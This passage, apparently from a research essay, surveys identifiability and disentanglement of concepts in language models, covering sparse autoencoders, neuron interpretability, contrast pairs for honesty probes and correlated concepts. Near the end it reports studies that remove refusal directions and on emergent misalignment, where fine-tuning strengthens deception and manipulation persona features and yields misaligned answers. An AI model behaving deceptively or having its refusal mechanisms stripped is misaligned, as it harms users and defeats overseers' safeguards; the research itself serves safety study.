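where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the distances the image moves per unit of each code dimension. For a fixed product of variances, the smallest possible error is 2 × 0.01 × ℓ₁ℓ₂.

If the dimensions are colour and size, the smallest error is 2 × 0.01 × 4 × 1 = 0.08. The encoder reaches this by storing colour precisely (variance 0.0025) and size more roughly (variance 0.04). If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each dimension mixes the two factors and moves the image by √8.5, or about 2.9, so the smallest error is 0.17. The rotated code holds the same information, but its error is about twice as large because it can't store colour more precisely than size.

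More generally, for a given decoder, the product of the lengths is smallest when the code dimensions move the image in directions at right angles. Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise pushes the decoder towards this arrangement around each point. Principal component analysis, or PCA, chooses similar axes. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to those already found.

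The bias helps only when the true factors move the image by different amounts and in directions that don't overlap. If colour and size each moved the image by 4, every rotation would give the same error, so the noise would not favour any of them. If their directions overlapped, the noise would favour some other set of axes over the true ones. Near-ties between rotations may account for some of the differences between random seeds in the 14,000-model study, although Rolínek and colleagues did not set out to explain those differences.

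Their analysis assumes squared error, a decoder that is roughly linear over the range of the noise, and a clean division between active and passive dimensions. They report that the simplified objective matched the real one very early in training on several data sets. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses the same geometry to show when the true factors can be identified. If changing different factors always moves the data in perpendicular directions, independence is enough to recover the factors, except that normally distributed ones can be recovered only up to a rotation among themselves.

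### Which parts of a language model can rotate

Most language models are transformers. The coordinates of their residual stream have no special status, for the same reason as those of word embeddings: a rotation of everything that writes to the stream, undone in everything that reads from it, leaves the model's output unchanged. Many transformers rescale the stream according to its length before each layer reads it, and this causes no trouble because rotation preserves length. (Any separate scaling of the coordinates can move into the weights that read them.)

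So a developer who wants to reserve a direction for deception can choose any direction without loss, because any trained model can be rotated into an equivalent one in which a given concept lies along that direction. However, rotation preserves the angles between directions. If deception overlaps with fiction in the original model, it overlaps just as much in every rotated copy. Removing the overlap requires changing what the model has learned.

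Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, those of a transformer's neurons have a special status. Reordering the neurons is harmless, but rotating them generally changes the result. Each neuron in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function. As Shone and Dunlap describe it, the neuron then adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Suppose two neurons receive sums of 1 and −1 and use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They output (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of the correct (1, 0). The neurons' special status makes it possible for training to line concepts up with them, but does not guarantee it.

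### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of seed

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. These assume that only a few of a model's many concepts are active at any moment, rather than that the concepts are independent.

A typical sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes feature activations *a* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), usually with many more features than *x* has dimensions. It then reconstructs *x* as a sum of learned directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training minimises

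‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …).

The last term, an L1 penalty, tends to make most activations zero. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input.

A sparsity penalty can favor one rotation over others that fit the data equally well. If one concept is active at strength 1, a feature along its direction adds 1 to the penalty. Two features at 45 degrees to it would each need an activation of 0.71, adding 1.41 in total. This resembles linear ICA, which relies on variables not being normally distributed, because a variable that is usually zero is far from normal. But here there are more features than dimensions, and different large dictionaries may fit the same activations about equally well.

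Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data and changed only the random seed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same pattern in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder, though ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

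The disagreement need not mean that the features are arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Their directions varied from seed to seed but lay within the same subspaces. This looks like the rotation problem on a smaller scale, since the data determine each subspace but not the axes inside it. Pooling features from several seeds produced more stable autoencoders without reducing the variance explained.

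That is fairly reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of a model, but less so for someone who wants to delete a dangerous concept. The concept might be rare enough to fall among the unstable features, and an edit to the feature found with one seed could then miss part of the concept. Removing the whole shared subspace would make this less likely, but would damage whatever else lies in it. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a feature is correct, since every run has the same inductive bias and could make the same mistake.

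### The case for single neurons

If neurons have a preferred basis, researchers may have given up on them too soon, and Cammarata argues that they did. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each sign a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

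Much of the improvement comes from interpreting apparent mixtures differently. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these meanings were unrelated. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, and he advises against treating them as precise.

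Other work supports parts of his case with firmer measurements. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only some of its groups of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is an easier test than telling a concept from its near neighbours. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

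Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, following all the ones that matter gets harder as models grow. The test doesn't measure meaning, so it can't confirm or refute the 90% estimate.

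On balance, the evidence that most neurons have a recognisable role is quite good. The theorem gives no reason to doubt it, because the nonlinearity provides the kind of bias the theorem requires. Neurons with recognisable roles are also compatible with overlap in the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to share space in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons.

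A part of a model may have a recognisable role that doesn't match the distinction a safety team cares about. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. A developer who deleted this neuron to remove hacking knowledge could also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

A model also rarely stores something in only one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. In the terms of the older research, neurons seem fairly modular but not compact. To remove a hazardous fact, a developer would have to find most of the neurons that contribute to it, and many of them probably also support related facts that the developer wants to keep.

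## What extra information makes a concept identifiable

The impossibility theorem applies to methods that use only separate, unlabelled examples. With the right extra information, a concept can become identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as order and scale. This information can be as weak as a record of where each example came from or as strong as the results of an experiment. Each kind works only under certain conditions, and a concept that doesn't meet them can stay mixed with another no matter how well training goes.

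### A variable that shifts the factors

The weakest addition is an auxiliary variable, a second observation paired with each example and related to its factors. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, suggest a class label, the time, or earlier points in a series. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the VAE's fixed prior *p*(*z*) with *p*(*z*|*u*), where *u* is the auxiliary variable. The factors must be independent for each value of *u*, but *u* does not have to specify what they are.

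Suppose several factories make discs, and we know which factory made each disc. In the first factory, colour and size are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives two variables that are also uncorrelated. In the second, colour and size are still uncorrelated, but colour has variance 4 while size has variance 1. The same rotation now gives variables with a correlation of 0.6, so they no longer fit the assumption that the underlying variables are uncorrelated.

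A nonlinear decoder can do more than rotate, so the theorem requires more factories. If each of *n* factors has a distribution with *k* adjustable parameters, *u* must take at least *nk* + 1 values, so two normal factors whose means and variances both change would need five factories. The shifts in the parameters must also differ enough that none is a combination of the others, and the decoder must never produce the same image from two different sets of factors. The iVAE then recovers each factor, up to order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling.

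Changes in the average alone are not enough to identify normally distributed factors. If the factories differ only in their average colour and size, rotated factors with rotated averages explain the images equally well. A team that collected several bodies of text with different amounts of deception could run into the same problem.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments of data, the factors that the iVAE found had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues also tested an older method, which trains a classifier to tell the segments apart. When a single variable was enough to identify the segment, the classifier became accurate without separating the factors.

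The guarantee assumes conditions far from those in practice. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists them: an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, an encoder that can express the true distribution of codes, and training that reaches the global optimum. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover text, which is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that it extended to discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that a result of this kind is possible.

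### Pairs of examples

Two related examples can reveal more than two unrelated ones. For instance, neighbouring frames in a video of a robot arm usually differ in only a few joint angles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that such pairs can identify every factor even if nobody knows which factors changed, provided the number that changed is known and fixed.

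In the disc example, the rotated code can't be right if every pair differs in exactly one factor, because repainting a disc changes both numbers in that code. The proof assumes independent, continuous factors, a smooth and reversible drawing process and unlimited data. It also requires that, for each factor, there are two pairs where that factor is the only one held fixed within both. Colour and gloss would not meet this requirement if they always changed together.

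The researchers accept that these conditions may not hold in practice, but the method they built on the proof worked well. It encodes both images, treats the dimensions that differ least as unchanged, and averages the two codes on those dimensions. The 6,000 models they trained on pairs from five image data sets consistently separated the factors better than 9,000 models trained without supervision. They could also use reconstruction error on the pairs to choose between runs reasonably well without labels, which nobody had managed in the 14,000-model study.

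Often people know what a pair has in common. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed what this knowledge guarantees by splitting disentanglement into two properties:

- A latent variable is consistent with a factor if the factor never changes while the variable stays fixed.
- A latent variable is restricted to a factor if changing the variable alone changes nothing except that factor.

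The second number of the mixed disc code, (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*), is consistent with size because fixing it fixes the size. But it isn't restricted to size, because raising it while the first number stays the same makes the disc bluer as well as larger.

| Information about one factor | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Labels for its value | Consistency |
| Pairs that share its value, while other factors vary | Consistency |
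| Pairs ranked by its value | Consistency |
| Pairs that differ in this factor only | Restrictiveness |

Labels alone therefore don't guarantee that a concept can be edited separately, because the mixed code can match every size label perfectly while an edit to its size variable still changes the colour. For a reserved concept, consistency means that nothing outside the reserved place affects the concept, and restrictiveness means that an edit there affects nothing else. Safe deletion needs both, so a team would want labels as well as pairs that differ only in the concept. The theory also assumes one latent variable per factor, so it doesn't cover models that store extra copies of a concept, as BERT does with gender.

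In practice the two properties tend to occur together. Shu and colleagues measured both in 864 models of simple three-dimensional scenes, each trained with supervision aimed at only one of the properties, and found a strong correlation between them. They attribute this to an inductive bias they can't explain, and think it has led other researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. A safety team might benefit from the same bias, but it has no guarantee that a language model shares it.

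Pairs have two further weaknesses. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) studied pairs in which one known factor changes by an unknown amount. They proved that two images with the same value of a factor may still receive different codes, so a code for "red" might mean something else in another scene. The information about a pair also has to be complete. When Locatello and colleagues gave an older method information about one changed factor but let others change too, its performance fell, and it fell further on data with more factors.

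### A small number of labels

Labels give the value of a factor, whereas pairs show only whether or how it changed. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labels are enough in practice. They trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of small images, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples.

They used the labels in two ways. First, they trained models without labels and used the labels only to pick the best run. Second, they added a term to the training loss that pulled each latent variable towards the labelled value of one factor, and held back a tenth of the labels for choosing between runs. Both approaches produced well-separated models, but with 100 labels, training on the labels did better in 70.5% of comparisons. Training on the labels alone, with no unlabelled images, did worse.

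These results come from experiments on small images, and most of the experiments supplied labels for every factor. A safety team would separate a few labelled factors and leave the rest mixed. Locatello and colleagues say this is a different problem, and that it is unclear how to adapt the existing separation scores to it. The colour experiments with reserved directions are closer to the safety team's problem.

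### Interventions and environments

The strongest information comes from interventions, which deliberately change one factor without changing the processes that produce the others. If red discs are usually large, repainting discs at random separates the effect of colour from that of size. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover factors that may influence one another. They use interventions and environments, which are data sets collected under different conditions.

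Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, point out that most guarantees in the field need about as many data sets, or environments, as there are latent dimensions. A model with 1,000 latent dimensions would need about 1,000 environments, each different in a useful way, so recovering every factor of a language model's data is unrealistic.

### What next-token prediction determines

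A language model receives a lot of supervision, because every piece of text comes with the token that follows it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how far this supervision determines the representation at the last layer. The model turns the text *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) and scores each possible next token *y* by the dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*), where *g*(*y*) is a learned vector for the token. The probability of *y* is proportional to the exponential of this score.

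Suppose two models with vectors of the same length *M* give every token the same probability after every text. The ratio of the probabilities of two tokens *a* and *b* is then also the same in both. Taking logarithms removes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

*f*(*x*)·(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)) = *f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*a*) − *g*′(*b*)),

where the primes mark the second model. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation. If *M* pairs have linearly independent differences in both models, the equations have a unique solution, *f*′(*x*) = *A* *f*(*x*), with the same invertible matrix *A* for every text. This needs at least *M* + 1 tokens, or 769 for the smallest GPT-2 model, which is easy to satisfy.

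Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last-layer representations were closer to linear transformations of one another than their representations at three earlier layers, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The matrix *A* can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, and one such matrix turns the clean disc code into the mixed one. A linear probe that works on one model still has an exact counterpart in the other, but the angles between concepts can differ. Of two models with identical outputs, one could represent deception and fiction at right angles and the other could represent them close together. (Rotations of the residual stream preserve angles, but the final vector can also be stretched, because it is used only to compute the token scores.) Prediction alone doesn't favour the separated version at this layer, so a developer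 who wants it has to add something to the training.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that the theorem relates two models' learned representations to each other, not to the factors that generated the data.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions or don't use all of them. Two models give the same predictions exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the token scores are related by an invertible linear map. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

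The theorem establishes when models with the same predictions share a linear property. For example, a linear probe might calculate, from a model's representation of a passage, how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" were appended. If the probe relies only on the parts of the representation that affect predictions, then either every model with the same predictions has this property or none does. The same would hold for a question about deception, but the theorem doesn't determine whether all the models have the property or none do. A deception probe that relied on parts of the representation that don't affect predictions could work on one model and fail on another with identical outputs.

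Both theorems require exactly equal predictions. Real models only approximate their training data, and Marconato and colleagues point out that an exact match is impossible if some texts never occur, because these models give every text a probability above zero.

### Recovering a few chosen concepts

Rajendran and colleagues show that the problem becomes much easier when only a few concepts are needed. They define a simple concept as a direction in a latent space, and its value as the dot product of that direction with an example's representation. Their data consist of one unfiltered collection of examples and several others, each filtered for particular values of one or more concepts. The filtering can be imprecise, with normally distributed errors.

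They prove that *n* concepts are typically identifiable from *n* + 2 data sets, however many latent dimensions there are. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space would need seven data sets, whereas the usual guarantees need about 1,000. The method does not require knowing which concepts each data set selects for. It recovers the value of each concept up to shift and scale, but nothing about the rest of the representation. As with next-token prediction, the angles between concepts stay undetermined.

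The theorem assumes that the chosen concepts are linear in the latent space and that none is a combination of the others. It also requires that, for any two concepts, some data set is filtered for the first but not the second. If every data set filtered for honesty is also filtered for politeness, the guarantee no longer holds. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94–99% of the variance in the true ones.

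Rajendran and colleagues then applied these ideas to truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, assuming that the model already represented truth linearly. An existing method computes a steering vector by averaging over pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. They argue that this works when the pairs are diverse, because differences unrelated to truth then cancel out. Steering with the plain average raised accuracy on a multiple-choice truthfulness test from 25.7% to 28.8%. Their own version, which gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current question, reached 29.5%. The model's prediction loss also rose, from 2.16 to 2.41 with the plain average and 2.61 with their version, so both methods affected more than truthfulness.

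### Concepts that explain differences in behaviour

Another approach starts from the model's behavior and uses no concept labels. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) sort a model's responses into classes and look for the concepts that would have to change to move an input from one class to another.

In the main example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for high-paid occupations and no for low-paid ones, but for occupations in between, its answer depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour. Moving between the two middle classes requires changing the person's gender, and the other moves between neighbouring classes require changing the occupation.

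The method learns a small layer on top of the model's activations that predicts the class and represents the difference between each pair of classes as a change in one dimension. It is guaranteed to recover the concepts, up to order and scale, under two assumptions. The log-odds of each class must be a linear function of the concepts, and for each concept, there must be some pair of classes between which only that concept has to change.

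With real biographies and simulated answers that followed these rules, the layer with the one-dimension constraint scored 0.86 out of 1 for disentanglement on Llama 3.1 8B. Without that constraint, it scored 0.05. The best pair of sparse autoencoder features scored 0.76, even when the researchers used the true concepts to choose them.

They also applied the method to real refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts. The method found two dimensions, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. There is no known correct answer to check this against, and they say the second assumption is hard to verify. The method could still help a team find a concept that nobody had thought to label, as long as the concept affects the behaviour the team examines.

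### Why contrast pairs can confuse honesty with tone

Safety researchers often look for honesty with contrast pairs, which match an honest answer to a question with a dishonest one. Suppose all the honest answers in a collection are calm and all the dishonest ones are excited. We can code each answer as two numbers, the first for honesty and the second for calmness, each 0 or 1. Every honest answer is then (1, 1), every dishonest one is (0, 0), and the difference within every pair is (1, 1). Detectors of honesty, calmness or any blend of the two would all fit the labels perfectly, and adding more pairs of this kind wouldn't distinguish them.

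Pairs with an excited honest answer and a calm dishonest one have a difference of (1, −1) in honesty and calmness. If they make up half the collection, the average difference is (1, 0), which is honesty alone. If they make up a fifth, the average is (1, 0.6), and steering with it will still make the model calmer. A trained classifier can do better than the average in this case, because a calmness detector gets a fifth of the pairs wrong and an honesty detector gets none wrong. The labels identify honesty only to the extent that it varies independently of everything else in the data.

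So a team should deliberately vary tone, length, topic, confidence and anything else likely to correlate with honesty. The pairs don't need to be identical in every other respect, which may be impossible in natural language. Shu and colleagues prove that two imperfect sets of pairs can be enough together. If pairs in one set may differ in honesty and tone, and pairs in the other may differ in honesty and length, training on both guarantees a variable restricted to honesty, under the assumptions of their theory. When they tested six such combinations on images, five came out as predicted, and they traced the exception to a training setting. However, the team has to know what may differ in each set, and an unnoticed difference present in both would remain mixed with honesty.

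### Wrong labels, missing labels and disputed labels

Random labeling mistakes are fairly harmless. In the few-labels study, giving each label a 10% chance of being random had little effect, as did reducing every factor to at most five values. In the balanced honesty collection, reversing a random tenth of the pairs shrinks the average difference from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0) but leaves its direction unchanged.

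Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose labellers get the same number of pairs wrong, but only pairs in which the liar is calm and the honest speaker is excited. The average becomes (0.8, 0.2), which includes some calmness, and more labels from the same people will not remove it. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors do. It would be more useful to know whether the errors correlate with tone or some other property.

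Missing labels matter for a similar reason. When Locatello and colleagues labelled only two randomly chosen factors per data set, training on 100 labels worked no better than using them to choose between runs. With 1,000 labels, training did better in 62.6% of comparisons. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely. For a safety team, that probably means rough labels for tone and topic are more useful than very fine grades of honesty. Gaps are also more dangerous when they follow a pattern. If labellers skip white lies because they are hard to judge, the labels don't determine where the model will place white lies.

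No theorem can settle disagreements over what counts as deception. With pairs and rankings, a labeller can judge that one answer is more deceptive than another without defining deception exactly, but the labeller still applies some standard. Goyal and colleagues avoid concept labels, but someone still chooses which behaviours to compare and what to call the resulting dimensions. If a direction is reserved for deception, whoever writes the labelling guidelines would in practice decide what counts as deception, so outsiders would need to see those guidelines to know what the direction measures.

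## Concepts that occur together or overlap in meaning

Contrast pairs don't separate honesty from calmness when the honest speakers in the data happen to be calm. This problem is worse for methods that train without labels, because they assume that the true factors vary independently. If the factors are correlated, a penalty on dependence favours a code that mixes them over the correct one. Many safety concepts are correlated. Deceptive text, for example, is probably harmful more often than honest text.

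### Why independence penalties favour a mixture

Suppose the large discs in a data set are usually red. Let *c* and *s* be colour and size, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let them be normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The clean code (*c*, *s*) has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats, so the penalty counts against it. The sum and difference of the factors, rescaled to have variance 1, avoid the penalty entirely:

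*w*₁ = (*c* + *s*)/√3.6 and *w*₂ = (*c* − *s*)/√0.4.

These two numbers are independent, but repainting a disc changes both. Another independent code keeps *c* and replaces size with (*s* − 0.8*c*)/0.6, which measures how large a disc is for its colour. Repainting changes both numbers in that code too. No independent code can give each factor its own number, because those numbers would be as dependent as the factors.

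*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proved that the problem arises even without the extra penalties, because an ordinary VAE's prior already treats the latent variables as independent. With the clean code, the VAE would generate small red discs as often as large red ones, although small red discs are rare in the data. Its average log-probability would be 0.51 nats per image below the best possible, which a mixed code could reach. With an independent prior, the clean code therefore fits data with correlated factors worse than a mixed code can, whereas the two fit equally well when the factors are independent, as the impossibility theorem shows.

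### What happened in trained models

Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models to see whether the helpful biases of real VAEs would overcome this. They used the same six methods as the 14,000-model study and sampled the training images so that one pair of factors was correlated. With the strongest correlation, one factor stayed close to a straight-line function of the other, with a spread of 0.2 of its full range. They scored each pair of factors by how strongly both were tied to the same latent dimensions, so a higher score means more entanglement.

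| Correlated pair | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect was large for the three-dimensional scenes in the first row and fairly small for the other two data sets. In the scenes, the best-scoring model under strong correlation had learned dimensions very similar to the sum and difference in the disc example. One dimension followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another captured the smaller variation across that line. The problem did not show up in standard separation scores, which average over all the factors.

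The same model could still reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination that never appeared in its training data. It encoded enough information about each factor but mixed the factors in its coordinates, so the problem could be partly fixed. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two mixed dimensions to the true factors cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, the score fell only to 0.15, about twice that of other pairs of factors. Weak supervision during training worked better and often separated the factors perfectly, even though the image pairs followed the same correlation.

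### Asking for less than independence

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that, even with full supervision, no method can store correlated factors in independent parts of a representation. It proposes requiring conditional independence instead. In the disc example, this means checking for independence only among discs of the same colour, or among discs of the same size. The clean code passes because one of its numbers is then constant. The mixed code (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*) fails because both of its numbers still vary with size among discs of one colour.

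*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. If colour (*c*) and size (*s*) again run from 0 to 1, and small red discs are rare but present, the clean codes (*c*, *s*) fill a square. The codes (*c* + *s*, *c* − *s*) fill a diamond and leave the corners of the surrounding square empty. The method pairs every value that one dimension takes with every value that the other takes, finds the pair furthest from its nearest actual code, and penalises that distance. This penalises the diamond for its empty corners but does not penalise correlation itself.

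On the three-dimensional scenes, the β-VAE's median separation score fell from 70.7 out of 100 with independent factors to 38.0 when one factor was correlated with all the others. Adding the new penalty raised these scores to 91.2 and 63.5. On the robot-arm images, the penalty raised the score from 25.6 to 32.8 with independent factors and from 11.8 to 16.1 with correlated ones. The weaker requirement helps, but correlation still lowers the scores considerably. The approach also needs factors with a limited range, because normally distributed factors leave no empty corners in any rotated code. The data must also include the rare combinations, and a developer working with text could help by writing some of them.

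### Causal separability

The cow on sand illustrates the difference between statistical independence and causal separability. Statistical independence concerns how often things occur together in a data set, while causal separability concerns whether they can vary freely. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

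Separable concepts remain separable even when they are correlated. If French text were disproportionately about men, an ordinary probe for French could learn to respond to text about men. Park and colleagues define a concept's direction from pairs of words that differ only in that concept, so the imbalance would not affect that direction.

They also wanted a geometry in which separable concepts are at right angles. As the work on next-token prediction showed, training leaves the angles between last-layer directions undetermined, so the ordinary dot product has no special claim to be the right measure. Park and colleagues replace it with a causal inner product, defined as any inner product that gives zero for every causally separable pair. Their practical version is

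⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *b*,

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the model's output vectors across its vocabulary. It rests on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one separable concept says nothing about the value of another.

In the mixed disc code, the colour direction is (1, 0) and the size direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their ordinary dot product is 0.6. If colour and size are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix *C* has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). The new product of the two directions is then 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But if colour and size had a correlation of 0.8 in the sample used to estimate *C*, the same formula would give the directions a cosine of −0.8, as if they were nearly opposite. This is why Park and colleagues sample from the vocabulary and not from running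 text, where separable concepts may well be correlated.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. All but one had a consistent direction, and most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles under the paper's causal inner product. Pushing the last-layer vector towards "female" raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

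The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* applied the same transformation to Gemma 2B and found that joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects were nearly perpendicular too, as were concepts in an untrained model with random output vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, even two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically only about 0.02.

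*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) measured the directions for 28 contrasts between languages in three models. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. The remaining overlap may be more informative, because it followed known similarities between languages, which random geometry would not explain. Adding these directions shifted the models' word probabilities but gave little control over the text they generated.

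The definition of separability is useful for safety even where the geometry is not. Deception and harmfulness are correlated but separable. A lie about a surprise party is harmless, and accurate instructions for a burglary are honest but harmful. Fraud and deception are not separable, because fraud is a kind of deception. The inner product is harder to apply because it covers only the last layer and needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. The essay notes that there is no obvious way to supply such pairs for truthfulness or sycophancy.

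### Refusal takes several directions

A model can also represent one concept along several directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that influenced whether a model refused a request. They found these in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Positive combinations of these directions also influenced refusal, so each model had a cone of them. The researchers couldn't rule out further directions outside the cone. Earlier research had suggested that a single direction determined refusal.

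The directions were perpendicular but not independent. When the researchers removed one from the activations, another became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the whole edited vector. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, in which removing either of two directions must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly passed, and removing these together had a larger effect than removing one. Refusal seems to depend on more than one mechanism, so a developer who reserved a single direction for it could easily miss some of them.

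Refusal also overlaps with truthfulness. Removing a refusal direction computed as a plain average difference lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on a truthfulness test from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a direction chosen partly to limit side effects lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, choosing the direction this way reduced the loss by 40% on average. Some of the apparent overlap therefore came from the method used to estimate the direction.

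### Undesirable traits come in clusters

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces it to internal features that represent badly behaved characters, or personas. One "toxic persona" feature was particularly effective at increasing or reducing the behaviour.

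In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after training that can cause emergent misalignment. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas grew stronger together, while safety-related features weakened. Amplifying individual features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

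The cluster seems to exist before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts it from models that have not yet had harmful training, and uses random directions as a control when removing or adding it. The study builds on an earlier comparison in which training on the same insecure code largely did not cause emergent misalignment when the code was requested for a benign purpose. That suggests the models respond to the kind of character who would write the code, and not only to the code.

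*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether training makes a model lose its ability to keep different personas distinct, rather than simply strengthening a bad persona, as others hold. It proposes to test this by fine-tuning the model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in different personas.

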